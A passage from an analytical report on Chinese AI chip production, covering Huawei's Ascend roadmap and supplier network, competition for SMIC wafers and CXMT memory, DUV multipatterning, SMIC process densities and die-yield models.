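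Ascend's sales in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of SMIC's progress, because Huawei had another source of dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, after a die matching one that Sophgo had ordered turned up in an Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

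Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Together, these units contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even with some losses in packaging, TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years. SMIC did make Ascend dies in that period, but Huawei could have sold about as many units if SMIC had made very few. The Ascend 950 is a better test of SMIC's production, because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more heavily on SMIC.

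### The companies around Huawei

After Huawei lost its foundry, it began helping another one catch up, on such a scale that the company's boundaries are now hard to define. Patel and colleagues say it aims to control the manufacture of the logic die, the memory and the package. They estimate that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It bought some of the machines for production and others for engineers to take apart and copy.

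Several of the companies in this network are in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. SiCarrier makes chipmaking machines, SwaySure was founded to make DRAM, and Pengxinwei, led by a former Huawei executive, set out to run a logic foundry. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, owned by the city government, is the documented investor in all three. The United States added Pengxinwei to its Entity List in December 2022, and SiCarrier and SwaySure two years later.

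Huawei's own disclosed shareholdings are mostly minority stakes, which it holds through an investment company called Hubble. They include stakes in materials suppliers such as SICC, which grows silicon-carbide crystals.

Control is harder to document than ownership. Patel and colleagues state that Huawei created SiCarrier, which had recently raised $2.8 billion, and that Huawei employees staff new factories dedicated to Huawei's chips. They "believe" that Huawei owns and operates these factories, but offer no ownership records. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, made a similar allegation in 2023, telling its members that Huawei was building a hidden network of factories with about $30 billion in state support. The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers, and no public budget confirms its $30 billion estimate.

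A company that is not on the Entity List can buy equipment that Huawei cannot, provided Huawei is not a party to the deal. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule, which depends on ownership, would not cover a factory that Shenzhen owns but Huawei supplies with engineers and directs. US officials would have to list such a factory by name or show that Huawei was the real end user. It is not known whether Huawei chose this structure to avoid export controls. Chinese cities often invest in local chip companies, so the same ownership could have come about without any such plan.

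Organising production lets Huawei correct mistakes faster. A foundry that serves many customers has to keep each one's designs secret and divide its engineers' time among them. Huawei can change a design to suit a weak process step, ask a friendly toolmaker to alter the machine, and send its own people to watch the result. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to work directly with SMIC on yields and the next process.

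They also cited reports that the new factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Later evidence doesn't show such a shift. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI still names SMIC as the manufacturer of the dies in the Ascend 950 and 960, and expects SMIC to make those in the 970 too. The network has been more visible in memory. The 950 is the first Ascend generation with memory that Huawei designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), though Huawei has said little about who makes it. Epoch AI thinks CXMT probably supplies the memory for the 950PR.

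### Ascend chips, shipped and planned

Huawei sets out its accelerator plans each September at its Huawei Connect conference. In 2025 it promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last, and scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. In September 2026 it split the 960 into two chips, the 960DT, now due three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR, due one quarter earlier, according to Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026).

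In the table below, the specifications of the 950 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and those of later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 910B and 910C do not support FP8, so their speeds are given for 16-bit numbers. Figures for the 910B are approximate because Huawei sold several versions.

| Ascend chip | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Peak throughput (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
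|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 2023 | Shipped | 0.3–0.4 at 16 bits | 64 GB | About 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 2025 | Shipped | About 0.8 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | First quarter 2026 | In mass production | 1 at FP8, 2 at FP4 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Fourth quarter 2026 | Due this quarter | 1 at FP8, 2 at FP4 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | First quarter 2027 | Planned | 2 at FP8, 4 at FP4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
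| 960PR | Third quarter 2027 | Planned | 2 at FP8, 8 at FP4 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | Planned | 3.6 at FP8, 14 at FP4 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | Planned | 7.2 at FP8, 28 at FP4 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Huawei says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs (large groups of linked chips) built with the 910C. If each has the full 384 chips, that comes to at least 384,000 accelerators, which is plausible given SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000 for 2025 production. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), an account of the 2026 keynote, reports that SuperPoDs with the 950 have also entered commercial use at scale, but Huawei gave no number for those.

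Huawei expects the 960DT to be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, but the air-cooled SuperPoD that uses it goes on sale in the second quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the third. Expected production volumes can change. In 2025 Bloomberg reported a plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to RCR Wireless. Epoch AI later estimated 430,000, the number that the remaining foreign memory could support.

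Huawei attributes the faster schedule to the Tau law, its programme for cutting the time that chips spend moving and processing data. Epoch AI's analysis, which predates the new schedule, suggests another reason an early 960 is feasible. Epoch AI expects the 950 and 960 to use the same SMIC process, so the doubling has to come mostly from more silicon in each package, and Huawei would not have to wait for a new process.

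The 960DT has twice the FP8 throughput of the 950DT and twice the memory, so both provide about 7 trillion operations per second for each gigabyte. If memory limits production, Huawei can build only half as many 960DTs from the same supply, so releasing the 960DT early would do little to increase China's total computing power until more memory arrived. Customers would still gain from faster memory and from having fewer chips to connect.

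Later generations rely increasingly on FP4, the shortest number format, for their gains in speed. From the 950 to the 980, FP4 throughput rises fourteenfold and FP8 throughput about sevenfold. Huawei's 2025 roadmap listed the 970 at 4 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The 2026 version raises the FP4 figure to 14 but lowers the FP8 figure to 3.6, so customers who need FP8 get a slightly slower chip than Huawei promised a year ago.

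Demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds what it can supply. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% in 2026, citing tight component supply, The Straits Times reports. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at the September event. Huawei has since shelved its foreign rollout to serve customers at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

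### Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the others

Huawei cannot fill its orders, which should give other Chinese chip designers an opening. Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, is the best-known independent one. Huawei licensed Cambricon's AI circuits for its Kirin 970 phone chip before developing its own. Cambricon's accelerators are now popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Patel and colleagues.

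Alibaba and Baidu design accelerators through their subsidiaries T-Head and Kunlunxin. Each runs a large cloud business that can use the chips, so a new design has a customer from the start. The chip designers and the engineers who write the software also work for the same group. Biren and Moore Threads are younger companies that design graphics-style processors and have no comparable in-house demand.

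Huawei covers far more of the system than any of these companies. 李 reports that Huawei's engineers have developed eleven kinds of chip for SuperPoDs, including processors, network switches, optical links and storage controllers. Huawei also makes the servers and sells them to telecoms operators and state-owned companies that have bought its equipment for decades. An independent designer has to buy or borrow most of these parts.

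Huawei's size also has a commercial drawback, because it runs its own cloud service and a cloud company that adopts Ascend buys from a competitor. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by RCR Wireless, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek were nevertheless expected to be among the main customers for Ascend in 2026. Companies that design their own chips still buy Ascend when they cannot make enough of their own to meet their computing needs.

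### Competition for wafers and memory

Chinese chip designers compete for the same few suppliers, especially SMIC for advanced wafers and CXMT for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's size could help the others if its orders pay for new processes and machines that everyone can later use, but it could also leave them without the parts they need for their own chips.

Wafer supply is the less serious problem. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. That leaves capacity for Huawei's rivals, although its phone chips use some of it. They see little strategic reason for Huawei to use scarce wafers on phones, since Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still order processors from TSMC. If Huawei's own factories succeed, they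 would free more of SMIC's capacity for companies like Cambricon.

Memory is much scarcer. The contracts are not public, so Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory and all the output of XMC, a smaller maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks that year. The quarter left for other companies would be about 500,000 stacks, enough for about 62,000 accelerators if each uses eight, as the 910C does. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and everyone else would have to share these, and then look for foreign stockpiles, smuggled stacks or slower kinds of memory.

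On these figures, Huawei does leave its rivals short of memory. The effect on China's total computing power is less clear, because a memory stack that goes into an Ascend would otherwise go into another accelerator. The total falls only if a rival would have done more with that stack. Cambricon's popularity with ByteDance suggests that some buyers prefer its chips for their work, but no public figures compare how much useful work Chinese accelerators do per gigabyte of memory.

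One argument for concentrating orders in one large customer is that it helps manufacturers learn. SMIC and CXMT get long runs of the same product, which makes it easier to trace faults and raise yields. Spreading the same wafers over six designs would require six sets of masks and test programs, and would provide less data on each design. Concentration also encourages software developers to focus on one platform. But a single design team's mistake would affect most of the country's supply, and buyers facing a 60% price rise would have few alternatives.

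More memory would ease the conflict even if Huawei kept its priority. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory falls to 65% by 2028. It also uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's capacity for this memory will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. The capacity left for other designers would then grow from 7,500 wafers a month to 35,000. Huawei would still take most of the output, but the other designers together would have more than the 22,500 wafers a month that Huawei gets at the end of 2026.

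## Printing advanced chips without EUV machines

SMIC's DUV machines cannot print the finest patterns of a 7 nm-class chip in one exposure. The company prints coarser lines and multiplies them with a series of coatings and etches. This is precise enough for mass production, but smaller patterns take more steps and leave less room for error.

### The limit of a single exposure

A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

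smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the half-pitch is the width of one line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and immersion DUV machines reach 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process. According to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, chipmakers can lower k1 by controlling how light hits the mask, which is the plate that carries the pattern.

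ASML puts the physical limit of k1 at 0.25. A mask with parallel lines splits light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get closer together. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to form an image of the lines. When k1 is below 0.25, it can collect only one, and the wafer receives uniform light with no line pattern.

With a practical k1 of 0.28, an immersion DUV machine can print a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm in one exposure, or a pitch of 80 nm. At the physical limit of k1, the pitch would be 71.5 nm. An EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k1 of 0.4 can print a half-pitch of 0.4 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 16 nm, or a pitch of about 33 nm. The tightest wires in SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so one EUV exposure could just about print them.

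Only some of a chip's layers need such fine patterns. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, reports pitches of 80 to 82 nm in several middle wiring layers, which a single DUV exposure can print. The difficult layers below these include the lowest wires and the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon through which a transistor's current flows.

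### Making two lines from one, then four

Self-aligned double patterning halves the pitch with a single exposure of the lines. Suppose a foundry wants lines 20 nm wide at a pitch of 40 nm:

1. It prints temporary lines, called cores or mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims each to a width of 20 nm.
2. It coats the wafer with a film 20 nm thick, which covers the tops and sides of the cores and the floor between them.
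3. It etches straight down until the film is gone from the tops and the floor. A 20 nm strip, called a spacer, remains against each side of every core.
4. It removes the cores with an etch that leaves the spacers standing. There are now twice as many lines, 40 nm apart.
5. It uses a second mask to cut the lines where the circuit needs breaks, and etches the pattern into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats the middle steps, using the first spacers as the new cores. The foundry again prints cores at a pitch of 80 nm, but this time makes them 30 nm wide and the film 10 nm thick, which leaves 10 nm spacers at a pitch of 40 nm. It then deposits a second 10 nm film over these spacers, etches the film and removes the first spacers, leaving 10 nm lines at a pitch of 20 nm. *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM*, by chentfred, describes the same sequence for the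 wires in memory chips.

The cuts are necessary because a spacer runs around the end of its core and forms a closed loop. Abercrombie, writing for the design-software company Mentor Graphics, notes that the core and cut masks look quite different from the masks used in ordinary printing, and neither looks much like the finished circuit.

Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed how SMIC prints the fins in N+3. The fin spacing in the processor cores was consistent with more than one patterning scheme. The fins in a nearby block of memory had a more complex pattern, and a single grid could explain both if SMIC prints template lines 128 nm apart and quarters the pitch to 32 nm. This first exposure is fairly easy for a DUV machine, with a k1 of about 0.45. The wires that SMIC apparently makes by double patterning at a pitch of 38 nm are harder to expose, because their template lines have to be 76 nm apart,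 which takes a k1 of about 0.27. Quadruple patterning therefore makes the exposure easier but shifts the difficulty to the films, etches and cuts.

### Errors, delays and layout rules

Spacers line up with one another because they all come from the same exposure, but the cuts come from later exposures, which the machine has to align with lines already on the wafer. To remove one line at a pitch of 40 nm, the edge of the cut must fall in the 20 nm gap beside the line, so the edge can be up to 10 nm from the middle of the gap. At a pitch of 20 nm, it can be only 5 nm away. Alignment error between exposures, called overlay, uses up part of this margin, as do errors in the size of the cut and the position of the lines. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for an advanced ASML DUV machine from 2022.

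A foundry can also print two sets of lines in separate exposures, with the second set in the gaps of the first. This gives designers more freedom, but any overlay error shifts half of the lines. If the lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide and the second set is 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

Spacers have a different weakness, which engineers call pitch walking. If the cores in the quadruple-patterning example come out 32 nm wide instead of 30, the final lines are still 10 nm wide, but the gap where each core stood grows to 12 nm and the gap between neighbouring cores shrinks to 8 nm. If metal later fills the gaps, neighbouring wires will differ in width and electrical resistance. Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm in N+3's lowest wires, which they consider consistent with quadruple patterning. In simulations of a quadruple-patterning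 process, Ai, Su and colleagues found that the thickness of the spacer film also had a large effect on the final shape.

Quadruple patterning takes longer than ordinary patterning. An ordinary layer needs one exposure and one main etch, while a quadruple-patterned layer needs a core exposure, two films, several etches and at least one cut exposure. Cuts that are too close together for one DUV mask have to go on separate masks. A layer with one core mask and three cut masks needs four exposures, so a lithography machine can finish it on only a quarter as many wafers a day. Wafers also queue for each machine, so extra steps delay the test results that engineers need to improve the process. Each step is another chance for a particle or a poor etch to ruin a die, which lowers the yield. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on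 N+3, mainly because of its tight metal pitch.

DUV machine time probably did not limit SMIC's early 7 nm output. When the United States, Japan and the Netherlands first agreed to restrict DUV sales in early 2023, SemiAnalysis counted more than a hundred DUV machines at SMIC. It thought they could support well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, more than twice SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. But SMIC would have had to take them from the production of mature chips, which bring in much of its revenue.

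Spacers also restrict what designers can draw. They produce long parallel lines whose width depends on the film, so a designer cannot simply bend one wire or widen another. This method suits memory chips much better than processors because memory repeats the same small cell billions of times. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of DRAM with a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in its memory array, using quadruple patterning and no EUV, according to 快科技. That is a pitch of about 24 nm, well below the tightest pitch in N+3. CXMT says each wafer yields at least 50% more dies than in its previous generation. The DRAM is good evidence that DUV can print very fine regular lines, but a processor's irregular wiring needs many more cuts and connections in exact places.

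### SMIC's processes from N+1 to N+3

SMIC's first 7 nm-class process, N+1, came to light in 2022 in a chip for mining bitcoin. N+2 followed in 2023, and heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that it is a close copy of TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7. N+3 came in late 2025.

From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced the distance between transistor gates from 63 to 57 nm and the height of the standard cell, the basic block from which designers build logic, from 252 to 228 nm. Together these changes cut the area of a cell by 18%. SMIC also reduced the pitch of the lowest wires from 40 to 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple instead of double patterning.

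Besides printing finer features, SMIC changed the layout of its transistors and cells to save space. It gives each transistor two fins, which makes the transistor smaller but reduces the current it can carry. It leaves one gate's width between neighbouring cells, where older designs left two. It also places the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate rather than to the side. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers, has the first two of these features but not the third.

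N+3 packs transistors about 5% more densely than N6, but Huawei's chips are still worse than those of its main rivals, which use newer processes. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. They attribute the gap to both the older process and Huawei's core designs, so manufacturing explains only part of it.

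Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. Hua Hong would still have to learn to run them at a good yield, but if it did, restrictions aimed only at SMIC would achieve less.

### Why N+3 has two labels and two densities

Teardowns indicate that SMIC's N+3 is a 7 nm-class process, although news reports often called it 5 nm before anyone had measured a chip made on it. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process.

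N+3's wiring partly supports its 5 nm label. Its minimum metal pitch is 32.5 nm, which is closer to the 28 nm of TSMC's 5 nm process than to the 40 nm of its 7 nm process. It is also smaller than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, which use the far more advanced 18A process. But a chip's density depends on the whole cell, and N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5, so it belongs at the dense end of the 7 nm class.

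The density figures differ too. Ahmad and Wagner give N+3 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei gives 155 million for what appears to be the same process. Huawei's semiconductor chief explains the higher figure in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, where He (2026) uses this formula:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The formula assumes that every gate position in a cell holds two working transistors, one of each electrical type. With Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of N+3, it gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per square millimetre. According to All About Industries, Huawei says it took three years to raise density from 126 to 155 million. The formula also gives 126 million for N+2's dimensions. The two sources therefore agree closely on cell size but differ in how they count transistors.

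Ahmad and Wagner use the Bohr metric, named after Intel's Mark Bohr. It averages the transistor densities of two common circuits, weighting a simple logic gate called a NAND2 at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%. A NAND2 has four transistors but usually takes up three gate positions, one of which separates it from its neighbour, so it has 1.33 transistors per position instead of 2. Ahmad and Wagner's results work out at about 1.47 per position for the two circuits combined, and 1.47 / 2 × 154 ≈ 113.

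The Bohr metric is better for comparing foundries, because real circuits need those empty positions. Neither figure gives the number of transistors in a finished chip, where designers also leave space for wiring. He puts area utilisation in Huawei's Kirin chips at 68%.

The table shows the results of both methods for several processes. The SMIC and TSMC dimensions come from Ahmad and Wagner, whose N+4 figures are a projection. The Intel dimensions come from slides that Mistry (2017) presented for the company. The Bohr densities of N+2 and Intel's 10 nm are estimates scaled from N+3's density by cell area.

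| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+4 (projected) | TSMC N6 | Intel 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 54 | 57 | 54 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 198 | 240 | 272 |
| Tightest metal pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | – | About 40 | 36 |
| Million transistors per mm², Bohr metric | About 93 | 113.4 | 137.8 | 107.7 | About 100 |
| The same, Huawei's formula | 126 | 154 | 187 | 146 | 136 |

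### TSMC's success and Intel's delay

TSMC showed in 2018 that a foundry could make 7 nm chips in volume without EUV. The chips' tightest wires had a pitch of 40 nm, which double patterning produces from cores 80 nm apart. TSMC introduced EUV with the follow-up process, N7+, whose only customer was Huawei, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

Intel tried to go further with DUV but ran into delays. Merritt (2012) reported in *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips* that Intel expected to introduce its 10 nm process in 2015 or later, and that Intel's Bohr called quadruple patterning "still economical". In April 2018, Intel was shipping only small volumes and postponed mass production to 2019 because of poor yields, according to Shilov (2018) in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*. The name "10 nm" is misleading here because the process has a density close to that of TSMC's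 7 nm.

DV Hardware's *Intel claims 10nm is hard because of lack of EUV* (2018) reports that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed the problems with its 10 nm process on defects from heavy multipatterning and on an unusually ambitious goal of 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process. Intel's tightest metal pitch was 36 nm, almost exactly the physical limit of double patterning, so the company had to use quadruple patterning for wires as well as fins.

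SMIC now ships chips with tighter wires than Intel's. It took a much smaller step to reach them, as N+3 is only about 1.2 times as dense as N+2. Smaller steps change fewer things at once, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find. SMIC could also learn from other companies' ten years of experience with quadruple patterning.

However, shipping N+3 chips doesn't prove that SMIC has solved the yield problem Intel had. Intel's new chips had to compete on price with its own well-tested 14 nm processors. Huawei can't go back to TSMC, so it may accept a yield that Intel would have rejected.

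### What SMIC's wafers cost

Public estimates put the price or production cost of SMIC's advanced wafers at up to 50% above TSMC's, but the evidence is thin. Chen's *SMIC reportedly to produce 5nm Huawei chips despite sanctions* cites an early 2024 Financial Times report that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a claim that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more to make. Both reports put SMIC's yield at about a third of TSMC's or less. The second report may repeat the first, and both predate the launch of N+3.

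The earlier report was about prices, which can differ a lot from costs. SMIC can charge Huawei a high margin because Huawei has no alternative supplier, or a low one if state investors accept poor returns. SMIC doesn't publish the cost of its advanced wafers.

Extra exposures alone would probably not account for a 50% cost difference. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling lithography costs at a 14 nm-class node would raise the cost of a wafer by about 19%. If lithography made up the same share of wafer cost at 7 nm, it would have to cost about 3.6 times as much to raise the wafer's cost by 50%. Added films and etches and low production volumes could explain part of the difference, though TSMC also has to pay for its EUV machines.

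A premium of this size on SMIC's wafers would matter little for accelerators. If TSMC charged $10,000 for a wafer and SMIC charged $15,000, the extra $5,000 would be spread across a wafer with room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies. That adds about $36 per die, or $71 for a chip with two dies, before yield losses. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei could afford a premium several times larger. SMIC's limited supply of working dies is therefore a bigger problem for Huawei than the price of a wafer.

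### How far DUV can go

N+4 would have to shrink the wiring again. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to start with shorter cells, with four of the lowest wires between a cell's power lines instead of five. To keep enough room for connections, SMIC would have to reduce the pitch in the next two wiring layers from 38 and 40 nm to about 36 and 35 nm. Double patterning can't get below about 36 nm even with a perfect process, so both layers would probably need quadruple patterning. SMIC could avoid quadruple patterning in one layer by spacing the wires more widely, but designers would then have fewer ways to route signals.

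N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible on its own, but that together the changes make N+4 harder to manufacture than N+3 was. Every additional quadruple-patterned layer needs its own films and cuts, and the connections between layers must line up with wires that are closer together.

Analysts expect DUV to stop near 5 nm mainly because of cost and yield, although the optics would allow still finer lines. Quadruple patterning could in theory reach a pitch of about 18 nm, and SemiAnalysis found that it could produce the 28 nm wires of TSMC's N5 with a comfortable k1 of 0.391. Experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) consider further advances unlikely to be economically viable. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to print anything denser than a 5 nm equivalent until at least the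 end of the decade, because it doesn't expect Chinese machine makers to offer a replacement for ASML's advanced machines before then.

SMIC could still raise transistor density without printing finer wires. Ahmad and Wagner sketch an N+5 process that moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front and shortens the cells to 170 nm. They estimate 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, 44% more than N+3. SMIC would have to thin the wafer and align new patterns on its back with the transistors on its front. Ahmad and Wagner don't expect the process to compete on cost with the leading foundries.

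A commercial foundry would abandon a process that costs far more per working chip than its competitors' processes, but Beijing may keep funding one for strategic reasons. SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that China could afford the extra cost of making 5 nm chips with DUV. More funding can provide machines and engineers, but it can't quickly remove the defects that come with so many steps. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 970 will probably be the first Ascend made on N+4. The chip is due in late 2028, eight years after TSMC began making 5 nm chips for Huawei's phones.

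## Yield, die size and usable chips per wafer

Defects ruin a larger share of big AI dies than of small phone dies. A simple formula shows how large the difference is and what Huawei gained by making its AI dies smaller and by using dies made by TSMC.

### A simple yield model

Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that each one ruins the die it hits. A die with area A has D × A defects on average, and the chance that it has none is:

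yield = exp(−D × A)

Doubling the area squares the yield. If half of all dies work, only a quarter of dies twice as large will work.

Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone dies work. Each die measures 137 mm² (1.37 cm²), so the defect density is D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work.

A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer of diameter d subtracts those that the round edge cuts off:

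dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

For 400 mm² dies on a 300 mm wafer, this gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. About 50 of these work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each, before any losses in packaging. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. All the yields follow from the assumed 70%, so they are not SMIC's real yields.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
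|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | About 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | About 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Close to the maximum size | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

The main die of the original Ascend 910 measured 456 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. The 910B and 910C used a much larger die of 665 mm², while the 950's die is smaller than the original's. In the example above, one wafer provides enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs.

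The 950 has 40% less logic silicon than the 910C and is slower at 16-bit arithmetic. *Ascend 910*, an online reference page, lists 0.55 PFLOPS for the fastest version of the 950DT, compared with about 0.8 for the 910C. But a wafer produces more 950s than 910Cs, so its total is higher, at about 14 PFLOPS compared with about 6.

This comparison assumes that SMIC's N+3 process, used for the 950, has the same defect density as the older N+2. N+3 needs more patterning steps, so its defect density may well be higher. If it were about 85% higher, a wafer of 950s would provide only as much 16-bit computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

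If Huawei had put the 950's 800 mm² of logic on a single die, a wafer would provide eight working chips instead of 25. The advantage of two dies depends on testing them before packaging. If Huawei paired untested dies, both would work in 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12% of packages, the same share as for the single large die. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could make Chinese AI chips commercially viable.

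More chips are lost in packaging. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who put the share of 910Cs that survived packaging in early 2025 at about 75%. At that rate, the 25 chips in the example become about 19. Each failed package can waste two good logic dies and the memory beside them.

### Clusters, spare parts and partly working dies

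Real defects tend to cluster, for instance where a machine has scratched the wafer. Ten defects on one die ruin one die, while ten scattered defects can ruin ten. Engineers often allow for this with a second formula:

yield = (1 + D × A / α)^(−α)

A lower α means the defects are more clustered. If α is 2 and the phone die's yield is still 70%, the yield is 41% for a 400 mm² die and 26% for a 665 mm² die. The simple model therefore probably underestimates the yield of large dies.

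Designers can also build in spare parts. On-chip memory usually has extra rows and columns, so the manufacturer can disconnect a faulty row after testing and use a spare.

A third option is to switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. *Ascend 910* lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 "Cube" cores, the units that multiply matrices. Selling partly working dies would explain these versions, although chip companies sometimes disable working cores just to offer a cheaper product.

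If cores fill half of a 400 mm² die and Huawei can sell dies with one defect in the cores, the share of usable dies rises from 35% to 54%, or from 50 dies per wafer to 77.

### Reported Ascend yields

Reported yields for the 910B and 910C range from 20% to 50%, and all come from unnamed sources. Potkin's *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*, a Reuters article from November 2024, gave about 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported nearly 40% for the 910C and a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. CSIS's sources rejected that figure in March. They said about 16 of the 80 dies on a 910B wafer were fully functional.

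The 910C consists of two 910B dies, so all of these figures should apply to the same die. The last column applies the simple model to a 665 mm² die.

| Date and source | Chip | Reported yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Potkin | 910B | About 50% | 0.10 |
| November 2024, Potkin | 910C | About 20% | 0.24 |
| February 2025, Financial Times | 910C | Nearly 40% | 0.14 |
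| March 2025, CSIS | 910B | About 20% | 0.24 |

For comparison, CSIS gives a yield of about 41.5% for Nvidia's first 7 nm chips from TSMC in 2020. At the A100's die size of 826 mm², that yield implies about 0.11 defects per cm². A 50% yield on the 910B would mean that SMIC's process had a similar defect density. That is hard to believe, since CSIS also reports that a shortage of inspection equipment was limiting SMIC's yields.

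The 20% figure agrees better with the 50% to 70% yields that CSIS reports for SMIC's phone chips. A phone-chip yield of 70% implies about 18% for a 910B die, as in the example, while 50% would imply only 3%, well below any reported figure.

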